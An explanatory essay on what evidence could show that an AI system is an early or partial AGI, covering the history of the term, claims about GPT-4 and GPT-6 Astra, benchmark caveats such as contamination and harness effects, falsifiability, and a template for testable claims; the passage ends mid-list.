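# What evidence would show that an AI system is an early or partial AGI

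## What AGI means and who has said it has arrived

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. Researchers usually contrast it with narrow AI, a program that does one task, such as playing chess, but they do not agree on a more exact definition of AGI. Since 2023, several researchers and company executives have said that AGI already exists, or that a particular system is an early or partial version of it, with some but not all of the abilities AGI requires. Other experts have disagreed, often based on the same evidence.

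### Origins of the term

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 conference paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud warned that fully automated arms production would make confrontations between great powers unstable. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that equal or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can serve in almost any part of "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They had to be able to replace people in jobs such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

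Few AI researchers noticed. The name spread through a book on approaches to powerful AI with broad abilities, which Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a few years later. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel came to think this too edgy, because narrow AI "is also real AI in its own sense", as he told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee now at Google DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so" and says he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years afterwards. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, dates the suggestion to 2001.

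Goertzel had considered "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same thing. But its opposite, "weak AI", is an unfair name for a program like Deep Blue, which plays chess very well, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel acknowledged that "artificial general intelligence" has faults too, since no real system is totally general and nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence means outside abstract mathematics.

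As Burnell and colleagues quote the book, an AGI has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, solves a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems that were unknown to it when it was built. Gubrud's standard was whether a machine could take over the work. The book's description also requires that the machine be able to learn new work, and a system could fail that requirement even while doing a great many existing jobs well.

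Both standards were far from what most AI researchers were then building. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, describes the term as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue, the system that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Some researchers felt that their colleagues had settled for mastering single tasks and lost sight of the original goal, a broadly capable machine. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative". In her view, it divided the field into people doing meaningful work and people wasting their time, although some of the work dismissed as a waste, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped advance machine intelligence.

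The meaning of AGI has changed since then. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had predicted machines that could both read Shakespeare and grease a car, and a later informal test was whether a robot could walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. Robots still struggled with doorknobs and laundry. Mitchell says common definitions of AGI then dropped the physical world and covered only cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

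A second shift concerns the level of ability. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, observes that many people now confuse generality with superhuman intelligence. A system can have one without the other. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do little else. The first large language models were general, even though they were barely articulate.

### Language models, agents and the vocabulary of testing

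Nearly all the recent claims concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model predicts the next word of a text. Given "She put the kettle on the", it assigns a high probability to "stove" and a very low one to "cloud". Developers train it by running it over an enormous quantity of text and adjusting its billions of internal numbers to make the right word more probable. To write an answer, the program predicts a word (or a piece of one), adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and, in recent models, to work through a problem at length before answering.

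Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's article that predicting words, though it sounds like a narrow task, is special because doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. While a chess program only plays chess, a language model can translate, summarize legal documents, write code and do other tasks, with no obvious limit to the range.

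An agent is a language model that can act as well as write. Software connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet, carries out the action the model chooses, and returns the result so the model can choose the next one. This repeats until the model finishes the job or stops without finishing it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch, the company showed the model booking a tennis court while it handled other tasks, and said it could fill in a draft tax return from a wage statement, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026).

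Researchers compare such systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One of them, ARC-AGI-3, will serve as an example for most of the other terms. It was made by the ARC Prize Foundation, a group that designs tests meant to expose what AI still lacks. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out by trial and error what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how few actions it needs.

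Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies, in the data a system was trained on. If a bar-exam question and its model answer are on a public web page, a language model may have been trained on both, so a correct answer is little evidence that it can reason about law. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend test sets that developers never see. ARC Prize keeps some of its games private.

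A score also needs a point of comparison, such as a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation recruited about 500 members of the general public, without selecting for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, in one of its test configurations, needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. The median excludes people who failed the level, so Astra is being compared with successful players rather than everyone who tried.

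The harness is the software around a model during a test. It controls what the model sees, remembers and can use, and it can greatly affect the score. Astra's best score was 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The same model's best score was 99.9% in a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between requests and to compress long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the higher figure as the score of the model and harness together. Burnell and colleagues think that testing the whole system is the right approach, since that is what people will use, but they concede that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent on picking up a calculator.

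A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. This can happen quickly. ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. That spring two leading models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18% on it. In *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, ddxgz took these scores as a sign of how far AI had to go. On 3 September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, posted that the benchmark was "now saturated". That is a fair description of the results with the second harness, but with the standard one more than a third of the scale was still left.

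### The main claims, 2023 to 2026

The claims below differ in strength. Some say that AGI has arrived and others only that a system shows the beginnings of it.

- March 2023. Researchers at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, wrote that OpenAI's new model GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. They presented it as an early and still incomplete version.

- Later in 2023. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, published an essay saying that AGI was already here. Their ground, as Musser summarises it, was that the language models of the day could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

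- February 2026. Four academics at the University of California San Diego, from philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, made the case in the journal *Nature*. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, concluded that it does, by reasonable standards. Eddy Keming Chen, the lead author, told Erika Johnson of the university that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models have it too.

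- March 2026. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had been achieved, and pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* recalls the episode.

- 3 September 2026. Brockman closed the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He said that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, Fried reports.

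- 6 September 2026. Huang wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived" with Astra, a model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, covered the statement for Fox Business.

ARC Prize, which had tested Astra before the launch, published both scores on launch day and called the model meaningful progress towards generalisation, but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". TNW reports that Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that the evidence for the label was lacking. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Goertzel, who popularised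 the term, tried the model and told Musser that it only did faster what he could already do himself, and that it still lacked a creative spark.

### Agreement on the scores, disagreement on the label

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes the scores. OpenAI's launch post quotes a member of ARC Prize, who praises Astra as the best model the foundation has tested and a "meaningful step change". ARC Prize stands by that praise but rejects the AGI label. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, also accepts the result. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls it "great and impressive" and is pleased that the model seems to build explicit symbolic descriptions of the games it plays, but he denies that any of this proves AGI. He questions how robust the ability will be on open-ended real-world tasks.

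The older disagreements look similar. Agüera y Arcas and Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, both know what language models can do. Agüera y Arcas considers the models general because the range of tasks they can do is open-ended. Bach replies, in Musser's article, that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the whole internet, so he thinks the same models fall short. Because he objects to how much data they need, a higher score on a test of range would not change his mind.

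Brockman himself called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took the remark as a sign that AGI had become a marketing term. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the public evidence could not establish AGI because no definition or measurement was stable enough to judge it by. A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold, which leaves no way to tell what result would have counted against their claims.

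## Stating the claim so that evidence could count against it

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", Microsoft's March 2023 paper on GPT-4, defined AGI, which Brockman and Huang did not. Its claim was still almost impossible to refute because of the words around the definition. The later claims use similar words, such as "first" and "the AGI era".

### The claim about GPT-4

Microsoft's paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" defined AGI as systems with broad abilities, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience, at or above human level, according to Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023). The researchers believed that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of such a system, according to the abstract, quoted in *Microsoft's Bold Claims of AI 'Human Reasoning' Shot Down By Experts*.

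Their evidence was a collection of examples from mathematics, coding, medicine, law, psychology and other fields. Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes several. The researchers asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and it proposed laying the eggs on the book in three rows with the laptop flat on top. It also wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, a program that judged a person's risk of diabetes, and a letter from Mahatma Gandhi to his wife supporting an electron for US president. In another example, it drew a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams. The researchers then deleted the code for the horn and asked the model to make the drawing a unicorn again, and it did.

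The unicorn is probably the most informative of these, because the model could not have worked out where the horn belonged in this drawing from a memorised one. But an example shows only that the model did something at least once. Since the researchers picked the examples, readers cannot tell how often GPT-4 succeeded or what it failed at. Ece Kamar, another Microsoft researcher, told the newspaper that the behaviour was not always consistent. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University noted that the paper's introduction calls the approach "subjective and informal". Outsiders could not repeat the tests, because the researchers had used an early version of GPT-4 that Microsoft described as more powerful than the public one.

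Few critics denied that GPT-4 had done these things. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told WIRED that there were "some interesting phenomena" followed by "some really over-the-top claims" (quoted in Siebel School, *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage*, 2023). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) likewise describes a dispute over the label, and a similar dispute later arose over Astra.

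### Marcus's objections

In *The Sparks of AGI?*, published a day after the paper, Marcus called the claim silly. He raised three objections, and each needs a different remedy.

The best-known objection is about wording. Marcus asked whether, if GPT-4 is an early and incomplete AGI, the same could be said of a calculator, Apple's voice assistant Siri, or ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's own sentences into questions. Each does something that people do with their minds but lacks many other abilities. The phrase "early (yet still incomplete)" sets no minimum, so it doesn't exclude them. The researchers would have needed to narrow the wording to answer this objection, because more data about GPT-4 would not have supplied the missing minimum.

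Marcus also objected that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about GPT-4's design or training data. The researchers said that the model solved novel problems, but nobody without access to the data could rule out that it had seen those problems in training. The objection is weak against the stranger examples, since it is hard to believe anyone had already published Gandhi's letter about the electron. It is stronger against the diabetes program, because programmers have posted many like it.

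An outsider can partly overcome the secrecy by writing new questions after the training has ended. Marcus's remaining objection was that OpenAI had begun to make this harder. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had told him that the company was adding users' experiments to its training data. If so, a question is no longer new once someone has put it to the model, and repeating it on a later version may test that version's memory.

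*Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much test material had reached OpenAI in this way. It found 212 papers from the ten months or so after ChatGPT's release that reported running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. For 90 of them, the researchers had used the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on whatever users typed. Those 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million test items from 263 datasets, in several cases with the correct answers, and none mentioned using the available opt-out. The total assumes that a paper used a whole dataset unless it indicated otherwise. It covers what OpenAI could have trained on, and nobody outside the company knows what it did train on. Still, Marcus was right that this was a serious risk. A fairly simple precaution was to use OpenAI's API, the interface for programmers, because the company's terms excluded material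 sent through it from training.

### How "incomplete" absorbs a failure

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted a clear way to separate scientific theories from metaphysical or mythological claims, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* (2016) explains. A single wrong answer would refute the claim that GPT-4 can multiply any two five-digit numbers. The claim that GPT-4 has an incomplete ability to multiply rules out almost nothing, because a right answer would count as evidence of the ability and a wrong one as evidence that it is incomplete.

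This happened with the Microsoft claim. Planning is one of the three abilities in the researchers' definition of AGI, and Marcus notes that they acknowledged GPT-4 could not yet plan complex tasks. That finding would have refuted a claim that GPT-4 was an AGI, but because they had claimed it was an incomplete one, the finding became a detail about which parts were still to come.

Other words in the sentence also make the claim harder to refute. "Early" implies that something will follow but doesn't specify when. "Could reasonably be viewed as" makes the claim about how reasonable people could view GPT-4, so a critic would have to show that no reasonable person could hold that view.

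Unlike the sentence that made the paper famous, another sentence in the abstract could have been shown to be false. It describes GPT-4's performance in all the tasks as "strikingly close to human-level". Anyone with access to the model could have tested this by giving the same tasks to a group of people and asking judges to compare the answers without knowing who wrote them. A wide gap between GPT-4 and the people would have counted against the claim.

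### Four readings of "early or partial"

Calling a system an early or partial AGI could mean at least four things, and evidence against one of them may not count against the others.

"Partial AGI" can mean that a system has some of the abilities AGI requires at human level and lacks others. For example, it might write as well as a person but be unable to plan. Testing this claim requires a list of the necessary abilities and a human level for each. The claimant also has to say how many abilities reach that level, because if one were enough, a calculator would qualify. The claim fails if fewer abilities reach human level than the claimant said, and testers can find this out as soon as they have run the tests.

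Later in 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a more ambitious claim of this kind in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, writing that the language models of the day had achieved "the most important parts" of AGI. Davis and Marcus (2023) replied in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* that we cannot know the route to AGI until we get there. If AGI turns out to depend on keeping a detailed model of the world up to date and planning with it, then language models in 2023 lacked one of the most important parts. This is a good reply, because we can count finished parts now, but ranking them by importance requires a theory of general intelligence that everyone accepts or a finished AGI to study.

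On one reading, an early AGI has every required ability, but only at a beginner's level. Google DeepMind's "Emerging AGI" level, which requires a system to do at least as well as an unskilled human at a wide range of non-physical tasks, is close to this. The claim that a system is an early AGI is easiest to refute on this reading, because a tester only has to show that the system completely lacks one required ability, which is possible today.

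The difficulty is deciding what counts as absent. Learning from experience was on the Microsoft researchers' own list. GPT-4 can pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's message, which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig regard as an especially important ability. But its internal numbers do not change while people use it, so it loses what it picked up when the conversation ends, unless outside software stores a record. People will disagree about whether this is a weak form of learning or whether the ability is missing. Whoever makes the claim has to settle this in the definition before anyone runs the test.

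*The ancestor of a later AGI.* Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also predicted that, decades from now, people will recognise the models of 2023 as the first true examples of AGI, just as they now recognise ENIAC, built in 1945, as the first true general-purpose electronic computer. The claim that GPT-4 is an ancestor of AGI would prove right if engineers later built an undisputed AGI with methods descended from GPT-4's, and wrong if they built it with some unrelated approach. Nobody can settle the question until that AGI exists, which may never happen.

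Until then, people can only argue about what kind of system will lead to AGI. In *Cargo Cult AI*, a 2023 critique of the idea that GPT-4 was an early AGI, Levine argues that neural networks find correlations but cannot ask why things happen, so AGI will need fundamentally new algorithms. If Levine is right, GPT-4 may not be a step toward AGI.

Part of the ENIAC comparison can be checked without waiting for later generations to judge. ENIAC could follow instructions in sequence, repeat them in loops and choose between them based on a condition, and an earlier machine, the Differential Analyzer, could not. An engineer could have confirmed this in 1945 without knowing anything about later computers. If language models have a similar property that makes them general, supporters of the comparison can name it and test for it now.

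On one reading, an early or partial AGI is a system that can do every task AGI requires but sometimes fails at each of them. Kamar's remark about inconsistent behaviour suggests this reading. Davis and Marcus treat reliability as part of what AGI means, and complained that the models of 2023 could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers or even follow the rules of chess. A supporter of this reading can accept both their definition and their examples.

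To refute this reading, testers need to find a task that the system never manages, and showing that it never does takes many attempts. A system that succeeds 3% of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of failing a hundred times in a row. After a hundred straight failures, a tester can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 3%, but not that it is zero. Zero would also be a poor threshold, because a program that types random letters will eventually produce a correct proof. The claimant has to name a minimum success rate, such as one in ten. Testers can then settle the question as quickly as they can repeat the tasks.

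The table applies the four readings to a pocket calculator, ELIZA and GPT-4.

| Reading | Pocket calculator | ELIZA | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some abilities at human level, others missing | Qualifies if one ability is enough, since it beats people at arithmetic | Fails: its scripted replies reach human level in no ability | Qualifies on a short list, for example fluent writing; on a longer one the required number decides |
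| Every ability present at a low level | Fails: it has no language and cannot learn | Fails: it cannot calculate, plan or learn | Fails if AGI requires learning that outlasts a conversation; otherwise open |
| Ancestor of a later AGI | Open, and true of almost any electronic device if "ancestor" is loose enough | Open, but its methods are not those of language models | Open until an undisputed AGI exists |
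| Everything sometimes, but not dependably | Fails: it never writes a sentence | Fails: it never solves a new problem | Open until someone sets a minimum rate and repeats the tasks |

The ancestor row depends heavily on what counts as descent. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, quoted in Communications of the ACM, calls ELIZA "the direct ancestor" of the internet chatbot, meaning programs that match keywords to canned scripts. GPT-4 shares ELIZA's purpose, since it also chats, but it uses none of ELIZA's methods and composes its replies word by word.

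Marcus's calculator therefore counts as an early or partial AGI under two of the four readings, and only in their loosest forms. His objection holds for the sentence the researchers published, which allows all four readings, but it would not hold for a claim that GPT-4 does every listed task at least one time in ten, because a calculator does not do that.

The table also shows how a dispute can go on indefinitely. Suppose GPT-4 gets a five-digit multiplication wrong. A supporter who has in mind a system with missing parts can say that multiplication is one of them. If GPT-4 gets the next multiplication right, the supporter can say that the ability was there but unreliable. If it never gets one right, the supporter can still call it an ancestor of AGI. None of these answers is unreasonable, but a supporter who switches between them never has to give up the claim.

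### What can be said for a looser claim

One might object that this is too strict, because intelligence comes in degrees. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig want a scorecard with many dimensions instead of a single yes or no. Their example is an arithmetic test with only five-digit problems, marked right or wrong. Small language models fail all of it and large ones pass most of it, so the skill seems to appear suddenly. If the test includes some shorter problems and gives credit for each correct digit, scores rise steadily with model size. A verdict of "AGI" or "not AGI" could hide gradual progress in the same way.

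Graded concepts are legitimate. People commonly describe a bridge as half built, and a surveyor can show that the description is false if there is only one pillar. "GPT-4 is 60% of the way to AGI on this scale" is just as open to refutation once the scale exists. A claim that something is partial becomes unfalsifiable only when the speaker leaves out the scale, the degree or both.

Another reply is that the Microsoft researchers may have been proposing a way to use a word rather than making a prediction. When astronomers stopped calling Pluto a planet in 2006, Pluto had not changed, and no observation could have proved them wrong. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for deliberately replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. Aguilera Briones thinks AGI needs explication, and doubts that more evidence about what systems can do will end the argument by itself.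 On this account, "intelligence" resembles what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept, one that people keep disagreeing about because calling something intelligent both describes and praises it.

Aguilera Briones tested a claim of this sort, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against several families of definition. The claim held only under definitions that measure task performance. It failed under those that require a high level across many abilities, a balanced profile of mental abilities, or efficient learning of new skills. Where AGI meant replacing human labour, there was too little evidence to decide. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so another judge might score some cases differently, but it is hard to see how rescoring could make such different definitions give the same result.

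In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) goes further and argues that a claim of AGI that doesn't state its tasks, scoring and resources is undefined, and so neither true nor false. That is a useful warning, but it seems too strict for ordinary speech, since people understood the Microsoft researchers well enough to disagree with them.

The claim about GPT-4 was therefore partly a proposal about how to use the term "AGI", and no experiment can refute a proposal. People can still have good reasons to reject one. A definition that includes calculators is not very useful, and one that leads people to trust a system with work it cannot do is worse. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, which does not make Microsoft's researchers wrong, but it is a reason to want the definition from someone else. Once people have adopted a definition, whether GPT-4 meets it is a question of fact. The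 objection to the 2023 sentence is that it combined proposing a definition with claiming that GPT-4 met it, so anyone defending the sentence could always answer a factual challenge by arguing about what "AGI" means.

### Moving the goalposts

Sceptics can make their position just as hard to refute by adding a new requirement each time a system meets the old one. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people dismiss a skill as merely mechanical once a machine has acquired it. Chess was seen as a sign of thinking until the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. For decades the standard test of machine intelligence was Alan Turing's, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. In 2025 judges picked OpenAI's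 GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, and the result got little news coverage.

Marcus has faced this charge himself. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* follows his lists of failures over several years. In January 2020 he published simple problems that GPT-2 got wrong, and concluded that it was time to consider investing in other approaches. GPT-3 solved most of them. He then listed 15 problems that GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 solved most of those. Each list was a testable statement about one model, and seems to have been correct when he wrote it. But he kept his broader conclusion about the approach after newer models solved most of each list, and never said how many more times this would have to happen before he gave it up.

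Changing a test is not always cheating, however. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) suggests that new tests may reflect a better understanding of what intelligence is. The history of chess as a test supports this view. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon proposed chess as a challenge for machines because people thought that skilful play required thinking, and he expected brute calculation to produce a weak player at best. Deep Blue later won by examining about 200 million positions a second. This showed that a machine could play superb chess without being able to do anything else, which was a good reason to stop using chess as a sign of general intelligence. Human exams have a similar weakness when machines take them. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine with a given score cannot necessarily do what a person with that score could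 do.

A sceptic who drops a test should therefore be able to point to a system that passed it without having the ability in question, and should name the replacement test before the next system arrives. Marcus has sometimes set out his tests in advance. In 2022 he wrote criteria for AGI for a proposed bet with Elon Musk, after consulting Goertzel and Legg, and he later agreed on a fixed list of tasks for a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig announced that AGI had arrived, Davis and Marcus could appeal to the 2022 criteria and accuse them of moving the goalposts to make AGI easier to claim. Marcus's main demand has also stayed much the same. In 2026 he still objected, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, that people were mistaking benchmark scores for flexibility in the real world. That objection needs a test of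 flexibility that a system could pass.

Some sceptics count failing a test as evidence that a system is not an AGI, but don't count passing as evidence that it is. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored no more than 3% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier puzzle benchmark from the makers of ARC-AGI-3. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* treats this as clear evidence that leading models fall far short of human-level general intelligence, but adds that a human-level score would not have been evidence of such intelligence. Taken literally, that cannot be right, because if failing a test makes it less likely that a system is an AGI, passing must make it more likely. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a system is an AGI, that any AGI would pass the test, and that half of all other systems would pass too. A failure lowers your estimate to zero, and a pass raises it to 33%. If 95% of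 other systems would pass, a pass raises it only to about 21%. A sceptic who treats failure as strong evidence may therefore reasonably say that a pass is very weak evidence, but has to give it some weight.

The sceptical counterpart to "incomplete" is "paradigm". Levine wrote that existing methods would not reach AGI without new algorithmic paradigms, and Davis and Marcus thought that AGI was probably "at least a few paradigm shifts away". If a later system does what they said was out of reach, a sceptic can reply that its developers found a new paradigm. The prediction is testable only if the sceptic says beforehand which changes would count as a new paradigm.

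*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) takes the most extreme position, that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system that would have to be modelled to produce it. The argument depends on this premise about mathematics, and no benchmark score could refute it. An undisputed AGI would, but someone sure that AGI is impossible has a strong reason to dispute any candidate. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suspect that sceptics unmoved by metrics may be unwilling to accept any empirical evidence. That is a fair suspicion about some of them, but a person who distrusts today's tests may still accept a better one.

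### A template for a testable claim

Both sides can avoid these problems by writing down five things before anyone runs a test: the definition of AGI, the reading of "early or partial", the tests, the pass mark and the result that would refute the claim. Majumdar gives a mathematical version of much of this list. A claim of AGI has to specify a set of tasks, how often each kind of task comes up, how to score performance, and a budget of computing, memory, time and outside tools. One can then require that

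P(score on a task ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where P is the probability for a task drawn at random from the stated mix, θ is the score that counts as success on a task, and δ is the share of tasks that the system may fail. With θ at 0.8 and δ at 0.05, the system has to score at least 0.8 on at least 95% of the tasks.

Majumdar argues that a very small change in the mix of tasks can be enough to turn a system that counts as AGI under this definition into one that doesn't. For example, a system that succeeds on 95.5% of tasks meets a 95% requirement, but if one task in a hundred is replaced with a kind that it always fails, its success rate falls to about 94.5%. Claimants or critics who choose the mix after seeing the results can therefore easily get the outcome they want.

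Here is the template, filled in with invented numbers for a claim that someone might have made about GPT-4.

| Part of the claim | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What AGI requires, and which people set the human level | An AGI matches the median adult on each of ten listed abilities |
| Reading | Which sense of "early or partial" applies, with a number | GPT-4 has reached that level in at least six of the ten |
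| Tests | The tasks and how to draw them, the exact version of the system, its tools and time, and the number of attempts | For each ability, 100 unpublished tasks drawn at random from a larger pool; one attempt each, through the API, without outside tools |
| Pass mark | The score that counts as reaching the level | At least the median score of 200 adults on the same tasks |
| Refuting result | The outcome after which the claimant will withdraw the claim | Five or fewer abilities reach the pass mark |

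The details address Marcus's objections. A calculator cannot reach human level in six different abilities. Because the tasks are unpublished, the secrecy of the training data matters less, and under the terms that Balloccu and colleagues describe, using the API keeps the tasks out of the next round of training. The random draw prevents the claimant from showing only the successes. The claimant should publish the whole plan, dated, and then report every result. The plan should also state which scores would be too close to call, because with 100 tasks chance alone typically moves a score near 50% by about five percentage points.

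The last row changes most for the other readings. Someone who says that every ability is present at a low level should set a low pass mark for each, and withdraw the claim if the system misses one. Someone who says that GPT-4 can do every task some of the time should have testers run each task perhaps 50 times, and name the success rate below which the claim is false. Someone who says that a system is an ancestor of AGI should name a year by which AGI will exist and a technical feature that it will share with the earlier system, such as a network trained to predict the next word. The claim fails if no AGI with that feature exists by that year.

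## Choosing a definition and a level before looking at the results

The same test results can support opposite verdicts when people define AGI differently. A 2023 survey of AI researchers suggests how much the definition matters. Their median estimate was 2047 for when machines would be able to outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for when machines would have taken over all human labour. The two questions sound alike, but the second also depends on people deciding to use the machines. Forecasters have since moved their dates much earlier, so the 69-year gap is more informative than either date. According to the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), even rewording a question about a single milestone can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

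Sarma and colleagues also describe people who disagree about timelines and risk even when they share a definition, have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data. Agreeing on a definition beforehand therefore won't end every argument about AGI, but it separates arguments about facts from arguments about what words mean.

### What each definition counts as the achievement

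Aguilera Briones sorts definitions of AGI by what a system has to achieve. Two definitions that both mention "human level" can fall into different categories, because one may be based on the tasks a system completes and the other on how quickly it learns.

The most familiar definitions of AGI are based on task performance. Legg and Goertzel described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. "Levels of AGI" (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, points out that this description doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

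Economic definitions are based on the replacement of human labour. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed testing a system by giving it $100,000 and seeing whether it can turn the money into $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues worry that testing only for profit could encourage harmful behaviour.

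Their own paper places systems on a grid of levels. Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors compare a system's profile of mental abilities with that of a well-educated adult. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, asks how efficiently a system learns skills that nobody prepared it for. Others, including Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, reject the term. They offer no definition and want researchers to pursue more specific goals.

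| What counts as the achievement | Example | Observation that would show AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Legg and Goertzel | The system does the cognitive tasks that people can typically do |
| Economic substitution | OpenAI's charter | The system works with a high degree of autonomy and outperforms people at most paid work |
| A place on a grid of levels | Morris and colleagues | The system does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills |
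| A profile of mental abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | The system matches a well-educated adult in each of ten abilities |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | Chollet | The system learns unfamiliar tasks from about as little experience as an ordinary person needs |
| Nothing | Blili-Hamelin and colleagues | None, because they set no threshold |

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, draw a simpler distinction between systems that can already do tasks and systems that can learn to do them. Suppose one program can do ten thousand jobs but can never learn another, while a second starts with no skills but can learn any job in a week. Under most performance-based definitions, the first is much closer to AGI, but under Chollet's, the second is. Further testing of the two programs would not settle which view is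 right.

Some people think that a real AGI would have to be conscious, or to understand things as people do, which is what the philosopher John Searle meant by "strong AI". Morris and colleagues exclude this requirement because scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in a machine. Anyone who accepts the requirement should say so before testing starts, because under it no benchmark score could show that a system is an AGI.

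### How well each kind of definition can settle a claim

A definition can be interesting and still be useless for settling a public argument. Aguilera Briones marks each family high, partial or low on five criteria:

- Testability: could competent people run a test and agree on the result?
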